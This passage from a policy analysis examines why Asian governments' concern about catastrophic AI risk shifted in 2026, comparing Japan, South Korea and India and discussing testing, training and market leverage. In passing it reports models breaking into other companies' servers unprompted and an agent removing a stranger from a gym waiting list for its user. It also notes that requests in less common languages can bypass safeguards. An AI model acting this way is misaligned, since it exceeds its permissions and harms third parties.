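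The South Korean government responded mainly by starting a new frontier AI programme. The science minister told parliament in October that cybersecurity threats were one reason for it. The programme is a real change of policy after Mythos, but it fits a fear of foreign hackers, or of being cut off from the best defensive tools, better than a fear of losing control of AI. South Korea also signed neither of the autumn's two statements on frontier safety.

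South Korea had other reasons to worry about cybersecurity. In 2025 hackers stole data on more than 20 million SK Telecom customers, and a breach at the online retailer Coupang exposed more than 30 million accounts. Neither incident had an obvious connection to frontier AI. After both, South Korea would have taken a powerful hacking tool seriously regardless of its views on AI in general.

### India named loss of control early but chose not to legislate

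India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics and information technology ministry published on 5 November 2025, list loss of control over AI systems among the main categories of risk, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. In this respect they are more direct than the Japanese plan of the following month. But naming a risk is not enough to show concern, so this doesn't establish that India was more worried than Japan at the end of 2025.

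The guidelines nevertheless recommend little that would restrain a frontier developer. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and they conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws can deal with most harms. They propose a national database of AI incidents, a group of senior officials to coordinate policy, and a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research bodies.

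The declaration from the Delhi summit in February 2026 put even less weight on catastrophe. It was mainly about spreading access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation on trustworthy systems. The United States, Britain and China also endorsed it, so it is weak evidence of how India differs from the host countries. But India, as the summit's host, chose the theme of "impact", whereas Britain had chosen "safety" in 2023. That choice could reflect the priorities of poorer countries as much as a belief that the danger is small.

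India has reacted sharply to a foreign model before. In March 2024, after Google's Gemini offended the government with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the ministry told companies to get official permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI to Indian users. It dropped the requirement two weeks later after the industry protested. The government was worried about political speech and the coming election, so the episode shows that a foreign model can provoke a government without making it more worried about catastrophic risk.

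The guidelines and the declaration both predate Mythos, so neither can show whether the model changed the Indian government's views. India's absence from the autumn's safety statements is weak evidence that the model did not, because governments have many reasons for not signing. Officials may also have responded through banking supervision or technical advice on cyber defence, which attract much less attention than a new law. A rise in Indian concern is therefore unproven, but it cannot be ruled out.

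### Before and after

The table sets the changes beside other possible causes. None of the three countries gained a frontier laboratory during this period.

| Country | Before the 2026 models | Contact with the models | Afterwards | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | May 2025: law to promote AI. December 2025: plan with no mention of mass-casualty weapons or loss of control | May 2026: early access to Mythos arranged. Summer: news of incidents during tests | July 2026: darker list of risks. November: outline of binding duties and penalties | Cyberattacks at home, foreign laws, uncooperative companies, a stronger government |
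| South Korea | December 2024: parliament passes a law with safety duties. January 2026: it takes effect | 2026: news of Mythos and the incidents | June to August 2026: lawmakers' bills. October: minister cites cyber threats in support of a frontier model | Data breaches in 2025, industrial ambition |
| India | November 2025: guidelines that name loss of control but reject a new law. February 2026: declaration on access and growth | 2026: news of Mythos and the incidents | Autumn 2026: no signature on either safety statement | No clear change to explain |

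A change of government explains little in Japan. Takaichi was prime minister both when the cabinet adopted the first plan and when the working group proposed penalties, although the minister responsible for AI changed. The large majority her party won in the February 2026 election made it easier to pass a binding law, but it didn't give the government, which had campaigned on growth, a reason to regulate AI. In South Korea, President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025, between the passage of the AI law and the arrival of Mythos. The government turned towards a second frontier programme more than a year later, under the same president.

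Domestic cyberattacks are a stronger rival explanation. Japan's parliament passed a law on active cyber defence in May 2025, and a ransomware attack stopped much of the brewer Asahi's production in the country that September. Japanese officials would probably have tightened cybersecurity in 2026 even without Mythos. But ordinary hacking does not explain why the outline covers biological weapons or models that enter other companies' servers without being told to. Where criminals use frontier models in their attacks, the attacks are also a kind of exposure.

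American policy probably mattered too, but more for access than for safety. The US government influenced when Japan could use Mythos, and its export-control directive in June showed how quickly foreigners could lose access to such a model. The July plan warns against "excessive dependence on any particular country or company", as the dependence explanation would predict. But the directive came in the same month as the draft revision, probably too late to affect most of the text, and the December plan had already called for Japan not to rely solely on other countries.

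Foreign laws are another possible explanation for the Japanese bill. The working group noted that California and the EU already put duties on developers, and it wanted Japanese rules to be compatible with theirs. Copying an existing law is easier than inventing one, and companies that already comply elsewhere have less reason to object. But both laws existed in December 2025, when the government was content with voluntary measures, so they help explain the bill's form better than its timing.

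The working group also complained that some companies had refused to cooperate when the government investigated AI under the existing law, according to 日本時事新聞. Such refusals would make any government want stronger powers, and they explain why the proposed penalties are for ignoring officials and not for building a dangerous model. They fit the dependence explanation well if the companies were foreign but hardly at all if they were Japanese, and the outline doesn't name the companies.

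### Does exposure explain the changes better than hosting?

Exposure explains the Japanese changes much better than hosting does, because exposure increased sharply while hosting stayed the same. More importantly, the official documents followed specific events. The government wrote about autonomous cyberattacks after a model that was good at hacking appeared, and a working group proposed a duty to prevent models from breaking into outside systems after models had done so. A general rise in anxiety about AI, or in the wish to regulate it, would not have produced such a close match.

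The trend among other governments also counts against the idea that hosting frontier laboratories raises concern. Haggard and McKinney observed in August that the United States had chosen voluntary measures for frontier models and the EU had delayed part of its AI Act, while South Korea and Japan were building up their rules and institutions. They still described Japan's approach as promotion and guidance, but three months later its government was preparing penalties. Americans had not stopped worrying, since Washington used export controls to force a model off the market. But Japan moved further towards binding safety duties in 2026 than the United States, which has the leading laboratories.

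Exposure still originates in the host countries. American companies built Mythos, and Japan got early access because an American company allowed it and American officials did not object. If proximity means early access to information, Japan moved closer to the frontier in May 2026, even though no researchers moved. Counting this as support for the proximity hypothesis would change the hypothesis from a claim about where the laboratories are to a claim about who gets to see the models, which is a claim about exposure.

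Exposure to news about AI can't by itself explain why Japan, South Korea and India responded differently. People in Tokyo, Seoul and Delhi could all read about the same models and incidents, so if exposure were enough to make a government act, all three governments should have moved in the same direction. Instead, Japan moved towards duties for developers and South Korea towards a frontier model of its own, while India made no visible move.

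Part of the difference may come from where the countries started. South Korea already had duties for very large models, while Japan had none, so Japan had more room to change. By the end of 2026 the two countries' rules were closer together than at the start of the year, which looks more like Japan catching up than becoming the more worried of the two. The countries' exposure also differed, because Japan arranged early access to Mythos for its government and companies, giving them more direct contact with the model than news coverage would.

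These explanations are reasonable, but they make the exposure hypothesis hard to refute. Its defenders can credit exposure when a government responds, and blame too little exposure or an earlier law when it does not. As with hosting, researchers would have to measure exposure before looking at the response. They could record when each government first tested a model, how many officials took part and how often domestic newspapers covered the incidents. They could then check whether the governments with the most exposure changed their policies most.

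Japan's history suggests that the effect can also fade. ChatGPT caused a wave of official interest in 2023, which led to the Hiroshima AI Process and, in early 2024, to the AI Safety Institute. But in May 2025 parliament passed a law meant mainly to promote AI. The second wave has gone further, perhaps because the danger was more specific. When a model finds holes in banking software, a banking regulator knows what to fix, which was not the case when a chatbot wrote fluent essays. If the bill stalls in parliament once the incidents are out of the news, that would suggest that exposure causes brief alarm more than lasting concern.

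Comparing ministries and agencies within the Japanese government would be a better test than another comparison between countries. Some have used Mythos or worked on the response to it and others have had little to do with it, but all share the same prime minister, culture and distance from San Francisco. If exposure raises concern, the first group should have hired more specialists and asked for more money for AI safety since May 2026 than the second. If both groups have changed equally, instructions from the prime minister's office are a more likely cause.

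## What each explanation implies for Asia

The best way to get Asian governments to take catastrophic AI risk more seriously depends on what causes concern. If concern comes from hosting a frontier laboratory, training courses and joint tests will achieve little in a country until it has one. If it comes from seeing what frontier models can do, governments could become more concerned within months.

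### Waiting for a domestic laboratory

If hosting matters most, concern should follow the construction schedules. In South Korea it should start to rise some time after the new frontier programme begins in March 2027, provided the programme gets close to the frontier. In Japan it should rise after Noetra's computing centre opens in June 2028, though probably by less, because Noetra's aims are narrower. India has no comparable date, so concern there should stay roughly flat, as it should in South Korea and Japan until those dates.

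Japan has already contradicted this forecast, because its government moved towards binding duties in 2026 without a frontier laboratory. There is also very little funders can do if the hosting explanation is right. Nobody who fears a catastrophe would build a frontier laboratory to make a government worry, since that would add a competitor to the race. At most, a funder could pay for safety researchers in Seoul now, so that officials have someone to consult if the programme succeeds. Researchers could record what the South Korean government spends on catastrophic risk before March 2027, because without a baseline nobody could tell whether hosting changed anything.

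### Access, incident reports and testing staff

If exposure matters, governments should get access to models before release, hire people who can test them, and share what goes wrong. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wants countries and companies to learn from one another's failures. Under the pilot, a ministry in Jakarta or Delhi could get the technical details of a serious incident instead of relying on news reports. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the pilot would need their cooperation to be of much use.

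Singapore also tests AI systems with its neighbours. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appears alongside summaries of two such exercises. In one, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages, and found that the applications behaved inconsistently and had inadequate protections across languages. In the other, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether AI agents could finish routine tasks without leaking data.

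These tests may do little to raise concern about catastrophe. In Japan, the government's new worries closely matched the incidents it had heard about, so officials who see an AI application leak data will probably worry about leaks. They would probably need to see a frontier model tested for biological weapons risks or loss of control before they worried about those dangers, and such tests usually require the developer's permission. Singapore has made a start by joining British and American model tests. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) also reports an agreement on frontier AI safety between Microsoft and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind most of Singapore's testing schemes.

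Japan has money for AI testing but few people to do it. According to Koskinen, the Japanese AI Safety Institute's funding rose from about $2.4 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to $56 million in the 2025 one. In April 2026 it had 31 staff, some of whom also held other posts, so the budget came to about $1.8 million per person. The institute had published testing guides and an open-source tool but no evaluation of a frontier model. If exposure matters, hiring people who can run difficult tests would do more for Japan than another budget increase.

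### Training, translation and paid posts

If the networks explanation is right, there is a stronger case for teaching people about catastrophic risk and then paying them to stay in Asia. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit established in 2024, probably reaches more people than any other such effort. It reports reaching more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries (AI Safety Asia, 2026). This figure counts the people it has engaged, some of whom may have attended only one event, and doesn't show whether any of them changed a policy.

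AI Safety Asia set itself a harder goal for the Delhi summit in February 2026. It requested $60,000, half of it for staff and contractors, to hold a session on how governments should handle AI crises that cross borders, followed by private calls with interested governments. It defined success as three or four concrete proposals developed with governments or institutions, at least one backed by a senior decision-maker. The session took place on 17 February. The organisation's public account two weeks later described the discussion but mentioned no such proposal, though it was early to expect one and any follow-up was meant to be private.

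The organisation also contributes to research. *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) reviews policy in 11 Southeast Asian countries and draws partly on six roundtables that AI Safety Asia organised. Chua, Tham and Okolo found a persistent gap in the development of national plans for managing AI risk. Such a plan is a better measure of success than attendance, because it requires a government to decide who would do what in an emergency. Officials can also take shorter courses. In December 2025, the Dutch institute Clingendael ran four days of online training in AI diplomacy for Southeast Asian officials, covering national security, disinformation and military AI (Clingendael, 2026).

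Tokyo mainly lacks paid work in AI safety. Koskinen counts about 80 AI safety events in Japan in the past year, and organisers there have also run ARENA, a course in technical AI safety. But people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications this year, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. Koskinen, who is seeking the money, estimates that another $2.1 million would let Japanese organisations hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027. By Koskinen's estimate, each would cost about $60,000 a year, compared with at least $105,000 for an entry-level researcher in the United States. The $2.1 million is less than 4% of the Japanese institute's budget, so it would be a fairly cheap way to test the networks explanation.

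Translating material on AI risk would be cheaper still. According to Koskinen, many Japanese decision-makers are willing to learn about the subject but don't have enough material in Japanese. If networks matter, a good Japanese briefing should affect what officials ask and propose even if no new model appears. Training courses could provide stronger evidence. If a course has more qualified applicants than places, its organizers could admit people by lottery and, a year later, compare the views and jobs of those admitted with those of the applicants turned away. This would avoid the usual problem that people who apply for safety courses are already worried.

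### Making safety part of adoption

A government that puts growth first needs an economic reason to spend money on safety. Singapore's is that companies hesitate to use AI they can't trust. In September 2026, while the heads of American AI companies were calling for slower development, the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wrote that trust was at the core of using AI with confidence, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026).

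IMDA put this into practice on 14 October, when it released a guide to checking which tools an AI agent used, what data it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, mentioned recent cases of agents misbehaving, including one that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list to get its user a place. IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited to test other companies' AI. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) adds that a new taskforce of more than 20 experts will publish advice on AI-assisted cyberattacks in the first half of 2027. Ng said the overall aim was to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence".

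Under this approach, a 2025 pilot paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that were using generative AI, according to IMDA. Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, reports that the wider scheme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026.

Commercial testing covers the risks that customers pay to avoid. A bank wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal account details, but has no commercial reason to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. The AI Verify Foundation, the IMDA subsidiary that runs the scheme, warns in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* that an accredited test does not cover emergent risks or later changes to a system. Catastrophic risks would often be emergent in this sense. The scheme is therefore weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, although Singapore is training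 testers and writing procedures that it could later use on more serious dangers.

If economic priorities explain low concern, arguments about security and reliability should persuade the governments of Japan, South Korea and India even when arguments about extinction do not. Security arguments may be better than reliability arguments at drawing attention to catastrophic risk, because governments already pay to prepare for disasters that seldom happen. In Japan, fear of cyberattacks led to a draft law that also covers biological weapons.

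Competition between neighbours is a separate obstacle, and the Taiwan News opinion piece that described it also proposes a three-stage remedy. Officials from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would first meet every year through semi-official channels, because Japan and South Korea have no diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Technical groups would then agree on standards for advanced models and a system for reporting serious incidents across borders. Finally, pairs of governments would run joint testing and governance projects, which could gradually merge.

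The proposal is deliberately modest because Chip 4, a semiconductor partnership that the United States proposed to the same three governments in 2022, has led to little coordination. According to the article, the causes are tensions among members and pressure from China. Shared standards could reduce the fear of falling behind a neighbour, but not of falling behind the United States or China. The plan has no budget or official sponsor yet, so its main value is as a low-cost first step.

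Dependence on foreign suppliers would justify a different kind of spending. In *AI-as-a-Service*, Quach and Huang (2026), economists at a research office for Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, recommend that governments be able to keep essential services running on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if a foreign company withdraws access. This would protect a country if an interruption like the June suspension of Anthropic's models happened again. But it could also make misuse harder to prevent, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. If dependence drives concern, spending on such backups should rise after each interruption, whether or not attention to catastrophic risk also rises.

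### How much leverage do Asian governments have?

All of this would matter less if Asian governments could do nothing about catastrophic risk even when they worried about it. Quach and Huang give some support to that view. American services account for 70–96% of chatbot traffic in most of the economies for which they have data, so most countries in the region accept the price they are offered and have little influence over a model's standards or safeguards. Anton Leicht similarly argues that countries without frontier models can neither tax nor license the developers.

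Optimists reply that the developers depend on Asia too, most obviously for chips. Quach and Huang report that the Taiwanese company TSMC earns about 73% of the world's revenue from making chips for other companies. SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three suppliers of the fast memory that AI processors need, are South Korean. According to *Who controls compute supply chains*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described non-expert, two Japanese companies together hold about 51% of the silicon wafer market, and Japan accounts for 29% of chipmaking equipment sales.

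But these governments would struggle to use chips to make demands about safety. Stopping exports would hurt their own companies immediately, and the United States could retaliate. Since July 2023, Japan has restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, which in practice limits sales to China. That shows Japan can slow a host country's progress when Washington approves, but not that it can put pressure on American laboratories. Going much further against China would also hurt Japan, because China buys around 30% of Japan's exports of such equipment and produces about 90% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Japan also has no legal power to control where its equipment goes after the first export.

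Asian markets are a more practical source of leverage. According to Quach and Huang, Japan, South Korea and ten Southeast Asian countries account for about 16% of ChatGPT's web traffic and may have spent up to $4.1 billion on OpenAI's services in a year. They would have far more influence together than separately, since even Japan, the largest of these markets, accounts for only about 4% of the traffic. Still, a smaller market can get companies' attention. Kashyap (2026) reports in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium on its AI law. The law took effect as planned on 1 March 2026, but gave systems already in use 12 to 18 months to comply. Kashyap wants suppliers to give their test records to the banks, hospitals and ministries that buy their systems.

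Purchasing rules apply only to what a company sells. Vietnam's rules would make no difference if a laboratory lost control of a model during training or internal use. Asian governments can therefore use their markets to gain some influence over misuse and unreliable products, but very little over the dangers that most worry people at frontier laboratories.

Testing and diplomacy could have a wider effect, but only if others cooperate. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If the proposal succeeds, developers elsewhere might adopt methods that Singapore helped write. In May 2026, Singapore also brought together more than 100 scientists from 13 countries to discuss AI safety research. Southeast Asian governments have announced a regional network on AI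 safety, according to GovInsider's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. None of these efforts can force a developer to stop, but they could help governments agree on what counts as dangerous, which they would have to do before setting any international limit.

The pessimists are therefore mostly right that an Asian government acting alone cannot stop frontier AI development, but it can still do much to reduce the harm. A country does not need chips or a frontier laboratory to protect its power grid from AI-assisted attacks, watch for unusual disease outbreaks or plan for the loss of a foreign AI service.

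### Whose concern is the standard?

Asian governments may have made a sound judgement about which of the dangers they face to tackle first, though asking why Japan or India worries less than the United States can suggest that American concern is the correct amount. In its account of Japanese policy, CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* similarly distinguishes "real social risks", such as threats to safety and human rights, from the risks of artificial general intelligence.

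Fraud is a strong example. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a UN report that hundreds of thousands of people work in Southeast Asian scam centres, many of them trafficking victims. Americans alone lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023. AI can copy voices and hold many conversations at once, and in one early experiment AI agents completed a scam without help 36% of the time. A Cambodian or Thai official who spends more time on this than on human extinction is dealing with a crime that is already happening and that local police can act on.

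Language coverage is another reasonable priority. Quach and Huang warn that models may perform worse in the region's less common languages and on questions about its laws and institutions. Even good relations between the superpowers may not help with such problems. In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) argue that a crisis line between Washington and Beijing would not protect Southeast Asia from the damage frontier AI causes there.

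The objection is right about what governments should do first, but it doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control would threaten Manila as much as San Francisco. If American researchers have good evidence of such a danger, Filipinos have the same reason to worry, and if the researchers are exaggerating, Americans should worry less too. The host countries also don't share one level of worry that others could copy, since young Chinese people are among the least worried in the world and young Americans are among the most.

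Local priorities and catastrophic risk also overlap more than the objection implies. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a request in a less common language can get past a model's safeguards, so people anywhere can exploit a weakness in one language. Someone could use the same gap to write scam messages in Thai or to ask for help with a pathogen. Testing models in Asian languages is therefore useful both to governments that care only about fraud and to those that fear mass casualties, and Asian testers are better placed to do it than most people in California.
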